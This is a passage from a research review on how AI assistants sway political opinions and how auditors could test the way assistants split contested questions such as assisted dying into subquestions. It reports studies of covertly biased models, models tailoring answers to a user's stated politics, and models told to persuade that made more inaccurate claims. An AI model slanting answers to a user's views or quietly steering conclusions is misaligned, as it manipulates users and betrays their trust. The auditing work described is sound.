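Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models details about the user. Stated political ideology affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers by 0.61 points on the five-point scale, GPT-6 Luna's by 0.68, and the open-weight models' by 0.83 to 1.48. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that MIT researchers found a similar effect when they collected more than 16 million answers from a dozen models during the 2024 US election. Statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed the answers to varying degrees.

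Tests of stance are hard to apply to answers that take no side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) examined how models answer questions about abortion from users with different political identities. GPT almost always took a position, and its answers to strongly conservative users split three ways between liberal, neutral and conservative. Google's Gemma never took a position. It first gave long answers covering both sides and, when pressed, responded that the question had no objective answer. The audit counts all 900 of Gemma's answers as refusals.

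That is a sensible way to measure stance, but an answer that divides the question into parts and leaves the judgment to the user would presumably count as a refusal too. Its subquestions could all favour one side without affecting the model's stance score.

The most realistic test took place in users' own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races from 31 October to 3 November 2026. A browser extension sent each question through the user's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Repeating each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation between answers. They had two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rate every answer from −3 (favours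 the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without showing them which setting had produced it.

Judges found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with memory on, its answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The sources and tone did not differ substantially, so the researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

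This is the best evidence so far that assistants vary their emphasis in real use while leaving the decision to the user. However, the results are preliminary and the effect is small. On the seven-point scale, the difference between personalised and unpersonalised answers was only about 0.1 points larger than the difference between two unpersonalised answers.

The audit could detect a slanted choice of subquestions if the slant favoured a party, but the ratings would not show which subquestion was responsible. In some of the questions, the user also named a consideration. For example, a user in Texas says that the cost of living matters most to them and asks whom to support for the Senate. ChatGPT has less to choose in that case because the user has already decided what matters.

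### Which considerations an answer keeps

Finding out whether an assistant chooses its subquestions fairly requires a record of which considerations it raises. The closest study to this is *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), which sorted the output of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4 into a standard set of policy frames, such as economics, morality, and security and defence. Morality was the dominant frame on blasphemy laws, fairness and equality were prominent on LGBTQ topics, and capacity and resources came up often on education.

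This method would quickly identify an answer about assisted dying that doesn't mention morality. It would be less useful for finding splitting bias, because a paragraph on safeguards and a paragraph on pressure might fall under the same frame. It also records only which frames appear, not their order.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tracked individual considerations more closely. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with another AI. A fresh copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. Finally, the model wrote a version for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 of these chains for each text.

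One text described three viewpoints on how organisations should handle personal data and presented each as something people believe. As the chains went on, the model increasingly replaced the viewpoints with a framework of "pillars" or "dimensions". A judge model rated the texts from 1 (viewpoints that people hold) to 5 (an analytical structure), and the average rating rose from 1.33 to 3.29. On average, fewer than one of the three original viewpoints remained. All the texts acknowledged trade-offs at the start, but only 59% did at the end.

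This looks much like an undivided answer turning into a divided one. The model's average advocacy score rose from 1.04 to 1.88 on a five-point scale, which is still low. A test for advocacy alone would therefore have found little wrong with the texts, even though they had lost most of their viewpoints. Some of those viewpoints may have been paraphrased rather than lost, because the researchers counted a viewpoint as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared.

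Another text was about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The arguments in favour were free speech and educational value, and those against were physical safety and the university's reputation. Ghafouri and Ferrara classed free speech and safety as strong arguments and the other two as weak. Across this test and a similar one on housing, the chains kept 25% of the content of the strong arguments and 14% of the weak ones. They kept almost equal shares of the arguments for and against, at 19% and 20%.

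So comparing the two sides would have shown balance, even though the weaker arguments on each side had mostly disappeared. Competition between the arguments seems to have caused much of this loss. The argument about reputation kept 38% of its content when it went through the chain alone, but only 15% when it went through with the other three.

About 200 people then read either the original text about the speaker or a version from the end of a chain. Agreement that the text presented both sides fairly was 6.46 on a seven-point scale for the original and 4.46 for the final version. Readers of the final version also rated safety as more important (4.43 versus 4.00 on a five-point scale), while ratings of free speech barely differed. After 100 steps, the texts retained 29% of the argument for safety and 27% of the argument for free speech, so counting how much of each argument survived would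 not have predicted the difference in how readers rated safety.

This method would detect the loss of a consideration only if the researchers had listed it. The size of the losses doesn't apply to ordinary use, because an assistant usually answers a user directly instead of passing a text along 100 times, and the experiment used only one model. The readers' opinions also changed less than their sense of fairness did. Support for hosting the speaker was 4.84 out of 7 among those who read the original and 4.71 among those who read the final version. That difference could be due to chance, although the second group was less confident in its position.

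## Whether answered facts move people's conclusions

A user who learns that the safeguards on assisted dying work will change their mind about the law only if they believe the finding and think it matters. When researchers correct one false belief at a time, people usually accept the correction but keep their conclusion. Yet people's conclusions often change after a short conversation with an AI model, sometimes by ten percentage points. Both results are well supported and conflict less than they seem to.

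### Correcting one belief

Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one survey the average guess was 28% of the population, and the true figure was 12%. People with more accurate guesses also tend to view immigration more favourably, so one might expect that telling everyone the true figure would make them more favourable too.

Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, used seven survey experiments over 11 years to test whether telling people the size of the immigrant population changes their views on immigration. Typically, some people read a Census Bureau estimate that about 12% of people in the United States were born abroad, others guessed the share before reading the estimate, and others read nothing. In one experiment, according to the political science website Good Authority, people's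 guesses fell by 6 percentage points after they read the figure, and by 11 points when the researchers corrected a guess they had just made. But their opinions on the effects of immigration, and on how much of it there should be, did not change consistently.

A 2016 draft by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin reports inconsistent changes. People rated whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). In 2006, those who guessed and then read the true figure averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to make people less welcoming. In 2008, it seemed to make them more welcoming, with averages of 3.53 for those who read the figure and 3.83 for those who only guessed. In two 2010 surveys combined, the difference was 0.10, which could easily be chance. Correcting people who had overestimated the most had no more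 effect than correcting anyone else.

Hopkins and his colleagues think the usual explanation may be backwards, and that people who dislike immigration for other reasons may guess a high number of immigrants because it fits what they already feel. If so, correcting the number would not change their reasons. Some opponents of assisted dying may likewise believe abuse is common because they oppose the law, in which case evidence that abuse is rare would not remove their opposition.

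Fact-checks of politicians follow a similar pattern. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In the first, people read a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, and some versions added official statistics showing that violent crime had fallen for decades. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters who read the statistics rated how much crime had risen at an average of 3.31 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.17 for those who did not. The statistics did not measurably change their opinion of Trump.

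In the second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, people read Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and a random half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. Trump's supporters accepted the correction at least as readily as Hillary Clinton's did. Five days later, those who had read it were slightly less likely to think Trump had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him.

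Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) found much the same on a larger scale in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*. They ran eight experiments with 17,681 people in the last two months of the 2020 election, using 21 false claims then circulating. Fact-checks lowered belief in the claims by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. Feelings towards the politicians and groups involved changed by less than a quarter of a point.

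This is strong evidence about candidates, but people choose a candidate for many reasons, and few supported Trump because of a crime statistic. The merits of an assisted dying law depend much more directly on whether its safeguards work. The immigration experiments are a closer comparison because they measured opinions on a policy, though the number of immigrants may not be what people on either side care about.

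### Choosing facts that matter to people

Other facts about immigration have changed people's opinions. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were irrelevant. They told a national sample of Americans how difficult it is to immigrate legally, and support for more open policies rose. Someone who thinks immigrants should "wait their turn" may reconsider on learning that few of them have a legal way to immigrate.

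A broader set of facts can also change opinions. In another study that Good Authority describes, people who learned about immigrants' economic progress and command of English, as well as their share of the population, became more supportive of immigration. Most of the change came from Republicans and others who started with more negative views.

But correcting a relevant belief isn't always enough to change attitudes much. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) corrected Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, a common complaint about immigration, and again found only a muted effect. The paper's subtitle gives the reason as "Motivated Reasoning and Shifting Goalposts". Shifting the goalposts here would mean that people who lose one argument for their position turn to another. For example,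 an opponent of assisted dying who accepts that the safeguards work might then say that the real problem was always pressure from relatives.

If people often do this, a divided answer should change more minds than a single correction, because it answers several objections at once. That would be good if the findings were selected fairly, but not if they were all reassuring and all about practice.

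*Factual Knowledge Can Reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment on gun control in which a random group of Americans received a large set of facts, some favouring each side, and a small payment for learning them. Their opinions became more moderate, and the change was still visible about a month later. This supports the view that people can use facts to reach their own conclusions. But a move towards the middle is also a change of conclusion, and someone who thinks killing is always wrong would not consider a more moderate view of assisted dying an improvement.

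### Explaining how a policy works

People often think they understand how a toilet or a combination lock works until someone asks them to explain it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether people also overestimate how well they understand policies, and whether discovering this makes their opinions more moderate (*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*).

In the first experiment, 198 Americans each explained, step by step, how two policies would work, such as a flat tax or a trading system for carbon emissions. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among those who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average distance from the middle of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a maximum of 3.

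The second experiment is the most relevant to dividing questions. Some of its 112 participants explained how a policy would work, while the others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Explaining made people's positions more moderate, but listing reasons did not change them. A purely factual division resembles the explaining task, and an undivided answer that gives the arguments for and against resembles listing reasons. If the result held up, it would be a good argument that dividing a question moderates people's views.

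In a third experiment, 92 people could keep a 20-cent bonus or give it to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

These effects have not held up well. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the second and third experiments with larger samples, including one of 405 people and one of 343. People again reported understanding the policies less after trying to explain them, but their positions became no more moderate. FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this work as three preregistered failures (the researchers had published their plans in advance) and also lists a failure by a second team. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce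 Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions.

Even the original result might not have applied to AI assistants. Fernbach and his colleagues thought that trying to explain a policy moderated people's views because people discovered they couldn't explain it. A user who reads a clear account of how the safeguards work doesn't make that discovery, and may feel surer than before that they understand them.

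### Trials with AI models

Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had no summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either the benefits or the harms.

Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.27, both modest effects. Support for related policies, which is closer to a conclusion about what the law should be, fell by 0.23 standard deviations after a summary of harms but barely rose after a summary of benefits.

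Each summary in this trial took one side, so the result resembles those of emphasis-framing experiments in polls. It does suggest that a few sentences of selected information can affect views on policy without any conversation. In an answer on assisted dying, a paragraph on harms might lower support more than an equally long paragraph on benefits would raise it.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and added 5.5% to veterans' services. Republicans who consulted the liberal model took 6.6% out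 of public safety and added 5.0% to education.

The other task is closer to asking an assistant a contested question. People gave their opinion on little-known issues, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and then used the model to learn more. About 81% of their first messages just asked for an explanation of the issue, and about 6% of people wanted the model's opinion. Biased models still moved people's opinions in several comparisons. People can therefore pick up a slant while asking only for information. This might happen to someone who asks an assistant how assisted dying works abroad.

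The neutral model also seemed to have an effect. On the two issues that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans became more liberal after talking to it. Fisher and her colleagues didn't intend this, and think it may depend on which aspect of an unfamiliar issue stands out to people. If so, this is the effect that critics of dividing questions worry about. But the trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the shift might come from answering the same question twice.

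*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied models that nobody had told to take a side. Before the 2024 US election, while Joe Biden was still a candidate, 695 registered voters each had a five-exchange conversation about his and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 people wrote their own thoughts on the candidates instead. Everyone divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after.

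All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, and his lead among the voters who talked to them grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. Much of that gain came from people who had been evenly split, 24% of whom moved to Biden. Few people changed sides completely, and the average allocation to Biden rose by only 1.6 points.

A trial by Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found a somewhat larger effect on policy issues. They measured the political positions of 43 models. Voters who then discussed an issue with a model moved towards its position by 3.5 percentage points on average. People who followed the news or had used AI models before were no less affected.

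### Persuading with facts

The largest of these trials tested what makes a model persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models argued for positions the researchers assigned, in conversations that averaged about nine minutes. People rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after the conversation.

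The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The basic one told the model to be as persuasive as it could, while others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or provide facts and evidence. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people's views by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

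Hackenburg and his colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. They did not vary the number of claims on its own, so some of this link may come from other features of fact-heavy conversations.

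Using more facts also led to more errors. Overall, 81% of the claims were mostly accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training a set of smaller models to be more persuasive also lowered their accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

The errors don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. The errors may occur because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

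This matters for dividing questions because a divided answer consists mostly of checkable claims. The four-part answer on assisted dying might contain ten, while an undivided answer about choice and the protection of life might contain two or three. If the findings support the same side, the divided answer could be more persuasive even though it never argues for anything. It may also contain more mistakes. But the loss of accuracy came from models trying to win an argument, and an assistant trying to inform the user has less reason to make doubtful claims.

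### Why the results differ

The table compares conversations in which the researchers had told the model to persuade with more ordinary ones.

| Trial | What the model did | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | Discussed two candidates' policies, with no instruction to persuade | 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden, compared with people who wrote down their thoughts |
| Aldahoul and Ibrahim | Discussed a policy issue | 3.5 points towards the model's own position |
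| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for an assigned position with the basic instruction | 8.3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for an assigned position with facts and evidence | 10.6 points |

Persuasive intent probably explains part of the gap between the top and bottom rows. But the top row also involves presidential candidates, whom voters already knew well, while Hackenburg and his colleagues used hundreds of issues on which many people had weaker opinions. An assistant answering a question about assisted dying isn't trying to persuade anyone, so its effect is probably closer to the top row than the bottom.

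An effect that small would have been undetectable in some of the fact-checking experiments. A shift of 2 points out of 100 is equivalent to 0.08 on the 1-to-5 scale that Nyhan and his colleagues used to measure opinions of Trump. Their estimates for Trump's supporters had a standard error of about 0.14, so chance alone could easily produce a larger difference. "No measurable effect" in that study is therefore compatible with an effect as large as the one Potter and her colleagues found.

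Coppock and his colleagues had enough participants to detect a shift of 2 points and found almost none, so sample size can't be the whole explanation. The amount of information likely matters too. A fact-check corrects one claim, while a model can make dozens, all selected to support the same side. At 0.3 points out of 100 per claim, the effect of a single fact would be close to the change of under a quarter of a point in the fact-checking experiments. On the immigration scale, it would be about 0.01, far too little for Hopkins and his colleagues to detect.

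This comparison is rough, and the number of facts can't explain all of the persuasion. The average condition in Hackenburg's trial had 5.6 checkable claims and moved people by 9.4 points. At 0.3 points each, the claims would account for less than 2 of those points. The rest must come from something else, such as arguments that contain no checkable facts, or the model's replies to a person's objections.

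Some of the persuasive effect comes from conversation. In two comparisons, people who read a 200-word persuasive message moved by about 7 points, and those who talked to the same model moved by about 3 points more. An answer that a user reads once is more like the message than the conversation, though many users will ask follow-up questions.

#### Beliefs and the weight people give them

A fact-check changes what people believe about crime but doesn't address how much crime should matter to their vote. A persuasive model can try to influence both. It might claim that an assisted dying law is working well and also argue that how well it works is the most important consideration.

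Under MacCoun's threshold formula, evidence that raises someone's confidence in the safeguards from 60% to 80% changes their conclusion if their threshold is 70%, but not if it is 90%. If the evidence moves few people in an experiment past their thresholds, the average belief will move much further than the average conclusion.

A divided answer that reports only facts can still change how much weight users give each consideration, because a user who reads four paragraphs on safeguards may infer that safeguards matter most. None of the AI trials described here separated this effect from the effect of the facts themselves. Researchers could do so by asking people how important they think each consideration is, what they believe about it, and what they conclude.

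#### Trust in the source

People can accept a fact but become more suspicious of whoever supplied it, which leaves them little reason to give the fact much weight. In the study of Trump's claims about crime, his supporters rated the accuracy of federal crime statistics at 3.0 on a four-point scale when they read only Trump's claim, and at 2.7 when the article used those statistics against him. They also thought the article was less fair.

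People who consult an AI model may trust AI more than others do, and people who trust AI seem to be influenced by it more. In Potter's trial, people who were more excited than worried about AI moved towards Biden by 2.6 points, while those who did not trust AI moved by 1.0. In the search trial, summaries of harms lowered policy support more among people who trusted AI. Neither study randomly assigned people to trust AI, so people who trust it may differ in other ways that make them easier to influence.

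A model that seems balanced may also persuade people whom an openly partisan one would put off. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden of the three models Potter tested, but it raised Trump supporters' allocation to Biden by only 0.8 points. GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, raised it by 3.3. Some Trump supporters who complained about a model's left-wing views ended up supporting Trump more strongly. Among people with no preference, the order was reversed, and Llama 3 had the largest effect.

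These differences are small, and the models differed in many ways besides their politics. But if the pattern is real, leaving the final judgment to the user might make a slanted answer more persuasive to the people most likely to resist it. A committed opponent of assisted dying would probably argue with an assistant that recommended legalising it, but might accept four reassuring findings from an assistant that made no recommendation.

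Recognising a model's bias may not protect people much from it. In Fisher's trial, people who recognised that a model was biased were influenced about as much as those who did not, though people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Warning users about an assistant's choice of subquestions may therefore not cancel the influence of that choice.

#### How long the effects last

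Conclusions that change during a nine-minute conversation may later change back. When Hackenburg and his colleagues contacted participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. At that rate, a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4.

The effect of factual corrections on beliefs also fades. In the 2020 election experiments, about two thirds of it remained after about a week, and about half after more than two weeks. The effects of corrections and persuasion both seem to weaken over a few weeks without disappearing.

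The immediate effect may matter most for many users, because they ask about an issue shortly before they vote on it or talk to a doctor. Others will ask again, and repeated conversations could reinforce an opinion that would otherwise have faded. Several participants in Potter's trial wanted to keep talking about politics with the model, but a single experiment with five exchanges can't measure how much repeated conversations would reinforce their opinions.

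### Same facts, different form

A fair test would give everyone the same facts and vary only whether the answer divided the question. None of the trials described here did this. Xu and her colleagues changed which side the summaries took, and Fisher and her colleagues changed the model's politics. Potter and her colleagues compared talking to a model with writing down one's own thoughts. Hackenburg and his colleagues changed the models, their training and their instructions. In each comparison, the groups differed in both the information they received and its form.

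A smaller comparison in the search trial comes closer, because it varied where a summary appeared on the page. Moving a summary of harms from the middle to the top made attitudes less favourable by a further 0.17 standard deviations. For a summary of benefits, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Placement had no clear effect on support for policies or on what people said they would do. Form alone can therefore affect how people feel about a topic, but the comparison is weak evidence that it affects their conclusions about the law.

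Ghafouri and Ferrara's rewritten texts likewise had more effect on how important readers considered safety than on whether they would host the speaker, though those texts had also lost content. Both results suggest that dividing a question might change what people consider important more readily than what they conclude, at least after one answer. The effect could be larger for people without a firm opinion. In the search trial, summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, and placing the summaries at the top also seemed to matter more for them. Many users have heard of assisted dying but few know how the laws work, so they may have firm views on the principle and still be open to influence on other parts of the question.

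The models in the conversation trials were also much weaker than today's assistants. Hackenburg and his colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. They found a larger difference of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different final training. How persuasive an assistant is when it divides a question may therefore depend more on its final training than on how capable it is.

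One of the main ways dividing a question can change conclusions is by changing which facts the assistant looks up. An assistant that splits assisted dying into four questions about practice will look up different facts from one that sets out the arguments for and against. A trial that gave both answers the same facts would measure the effects of headings, order and repetition, but not the effect of looking up different facts. Measuring that would take a second comparison, in which the assistant chose its own facts for each kind of answer.

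## How to audit an assistant's division of a question

No outside auditor seems to have published a full test of how an assistant divides contested questions, but most of the methods for one already exist. An audit would have two parts. In a text audit, the auditor examines the answers, which can show whether they are neutral in coverage. In a user trial, the auditor measures what people conclude after reading them, which is the only way to test neutrality in outcome. The text audit is much cheaper, so the auditor should run it on many questions and save the trial for a few. Those few should include some whose answers had even coverage, since even coverage doesn't guarantee a neutral outcome.

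| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Choose questions and neutral wordings | Yes |
| Collect repeated answers | Yes |
| Extract the subquestions | Partly: researchers have checked answers against subquestions written by a model |
| Ask committed people which subquestions matter | Partly: researchers have collected people's views, but not their subquestions |
| Score coverage for each side | Partly: researchers have scored coverage for a whole population |
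| Reorder, merge, split and swap the parts | Partly: researchers have reworded users' questions |
| Check the graders | Yes |
| Randomise people to different answers | Yes, but apparently not to rival divisions of one question |
| Show people the rival division afterwards | Apparently none with AI assistants |

### Collecting the answers

An auditor first needs question wordings that both sides accept. For each of their 20 issues, Stray and colleagues searched past surveys for one question that captured the main disagreement, such as "Should abortion be legal?" The auditor could do the same for assisted dying, then ask a few people on each side whether the wording favours their opponents.

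Besides neutral wordings, the auditor should test versions in which the user supports or opposes legalisation, because many users reveal an opinion when they ask. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models cover fewer perspectives when given the user's beliefs. The auditor can use the script in Joan Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, in which the user reveals a view over several turns, asks the question, then presses twice for a direct answer. Pressing is useful because an assistant might divide the question at first and give a verdict only when the user insists.

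Answers also vary at random. Timoneda collected 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and user identity. With 50 answers, the estimated share that mention a given subquestion has a standard error of at most 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a subquestion that nearly always appears from one that rarely does. Refusals should count as results, as they did in Timoneda's study.

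Where possible, the auditor should collect answers from the apps people use. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that most audits query models through a programming interface, while the apps add instructions, tools and personalisation. The auditor should also record the model version and repeat the audit when it changes. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

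### Extracting the subquestions

The idea of scoring answers by the subquestions they cover comes from Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* They had GPT-4 break 200 complex questions into about 4,000 subquestions and label each as core, background or follow-up. Three AI search engines missed about half of the core subquestions. They also used GPT-4 to check whether answers covered each subquestion, and its labels matched human judgments in 83% of 100 cases.

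Coders often disagreed about which subquestions were core. Individually, they matched the majority label only 75% of the time, even on questions like why the price of natural gas had risen. On assisted dying, their disagreements would probably follow their values. A list written by a model is also a poor standard for judging models. If GPT-4 tends to produce subquestions about practice, its list will favour answers that focus on practice.

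An auditor studying how an assistant divides a question should start from the assistant's answer. Two coders would independently list every subquestion the answer addresses, including any not phrased as a question. They need a rule for counting, such as treating two subquestions as separate if someone could answer one and leave the other open. For each subquestion, they would record whether it is factual or evaluative, how many words it gets, where it first appears and which side the finding favours.

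### Asking people who care about the question

The standard for coverage should come from people with firm views on each side. The nearest precedent is *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,208 Americans on 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

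The eight models covered about 39% of viewpoints on average. Together, they covered only 69%.

But people can feel represented by an answer that omits their main reason, as some opponents of assisted dying might with the four-part answer. So before showing any AI answer to people committed to each side, the auditor should ask them what someone would need to consider to answer the question well. Each side would then merge duplicate suggestions and vote for the six subquestions that matter most. For assisted dying, these groups might include campaigners, doctors, clergy and disabled people.

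Having a model play the two sides would be cheaper, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a varied set of views may include some that nobody in the relevant population holds. Their survey found only four eligible studies of whether models cover the range of people's views. All four treated the population as a single group, so a separate standard for each side would be largely new.

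### Scoring coverage

A side's coverage score is the share of the subquestions on its list that the answer addresses. Suppose an assistant gives the four-part answer on assisted dying and adds a fifth part on pain that palliative care cannot relieve. The lists below are invented.

| Supporters' list | Covered? | Opponents' list | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people use the law? | Yes | May a doctor ever kill a patient? | No |
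| How much pain can palliative care not relieve? | Yes | Does anyone pressure vulnerable people? | Yes |
| Do the safeguards work? | Yes | Do the safeguards work? | Yes |
| Does anyone pressure vulnerable people? | Yes | Will the law expand to more people? | No |
| What happens to palliative care? | Yes | Does the law imply that some lives are worth less? | No |
| Is there a right to choose how to die? | No | Will patients trust doctors less? | No |

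Supporters' coverage is 5/6 (0.83), and opponents' coverage is 2/6 (0.33). The answer is not neutral in coverage, even though it never takes a side and most of its parts are about possible harms.

These scores give every item equal weight, so a side could change its score by splitting one concern into three. Each side should also divide 100 points among its own items. If supporters gave 50 points to the right to choose, their coverage would fall from 0.83 to 0.50. If opponents gave 40 points to safeguards and pressure together, theirs would rise to 0.40. The gap between the two sides would shrink from 0.50 to 0.10, so an auditor should report both the equal-weight and the point-weighted scores.

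Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it. In their gun control example, an answer that represents two of six viewpoints scores 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them, because about two thirds of participants held one of those two. Weighting by popularity would favour whichever side has more supporters, so weighting by importance within each side is a better test of neutrality.

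Better coverage may not make an answer seem more neutral. Among seven models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted to readers in another study. The correlation was moderate and, with so few models, could easily be due to chance, but it is a good reason to measure approval separately from coverage.

### Rearranging the parts

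The auditor can also test whether the assistant's own summary depends on how it divided the question. The auditor would take the findings from one answer, give them to a fresh copy of the assistant and ask for a two-sentence summary of what they suggest about legalisation. The auditor would then repeat this with four kinds of change:

- **Reorder:** put palliative care first and safeguards last.
- **Merge:** put the findings on safeguards and pressure under one heading.
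- **Split:** put the findings on pressure under separate headings for relatives, hospitals and insurers.
- **Swap:** replace the part on how many people use the law with one on what doctors owe their patients.

Reordering, merging or splitting the parts should not change the summary, because the information stays the same. Swapping some parts for others changes the information, so a different summary may be reasonable. The size of the difference shows how much the summary depends on which parts the assistant chose. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did something similar with the terms and premises in users' questions, but nobody seems to have tried it with the parts of an answer.

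Some summaries will differ by chance, so the auditor needs many summaries of the original arrangement for comparison. With 50 summaries of each arrangement, the share favouring legalisation would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The test measures only how the arrangement affects the assistant, and human readers may be more or less sensitive to it.

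### Checking the graders

Coding thousands of answers by hand takes a long time, so most auditors will want models to do some of the grading. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed on 93.9% of classifications. Researchers usually correct such figures for chance with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Timoneda reports a kappa of 0.885, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 47% agreement. The two graders agreed less closely with a human coder (a kappa of 0.71 on 700 answers). Because both graders were also among the systems in the study, Timoneda recalculated the results using each grader alone, and the main findings held.

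Graders can agree and still be wrong. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three grader models with different political leanings agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but they gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5 towards the left, on a scale where a clearly left-leaning answer scored 50.1. The auditor should include test answers whose correct grade is known in advance, such as one that omits the duty not to kill, and check whether the graders notice the omission.

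Who made the grader also affects its verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that models from four families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of two answers reversed the graders' preference in 55% of pairs. Stronger graders do better, but one of the strongest tested in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts. Adding more models as graders helped less than expected because they tended to make the same mistakes.

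Judging which side an answer favours seems especially hard. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three models grade the same written answers, pairs of models agreed only 61% to 72% of the time on whether an answer was for, against or neutral. Judging whether an answer addresses a named subquestion is probably easier, and grading one answer at a time prevents the order in which answers are shown from affecting the grades.

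A reasonable approach is to use two models as graders, each from a different developer and neither from the assistant's own, and have two people check a few hundred of the models' decisions. The graders should not know which assistant wrote an answer or which side proposed a subquestion. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, similarly used a second grader from another model family, hid country names in some answers, and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the models' scores.

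### Designing the user trial

The trial would randomly assign people to one of five groups.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| No answer | A text of similar length on an unrelated subject |
| Undivided answer | The main considerations on each side, without subquestions |
| Supporters' division | Answers to the subquestions that supporters ranked highest |
| Opponents' division | Answers to the subquestions that opponents ranked highest |
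| Division with values | Factual subquestions plus evaluative ones, such as whether a doctor may ever end a patient's life |

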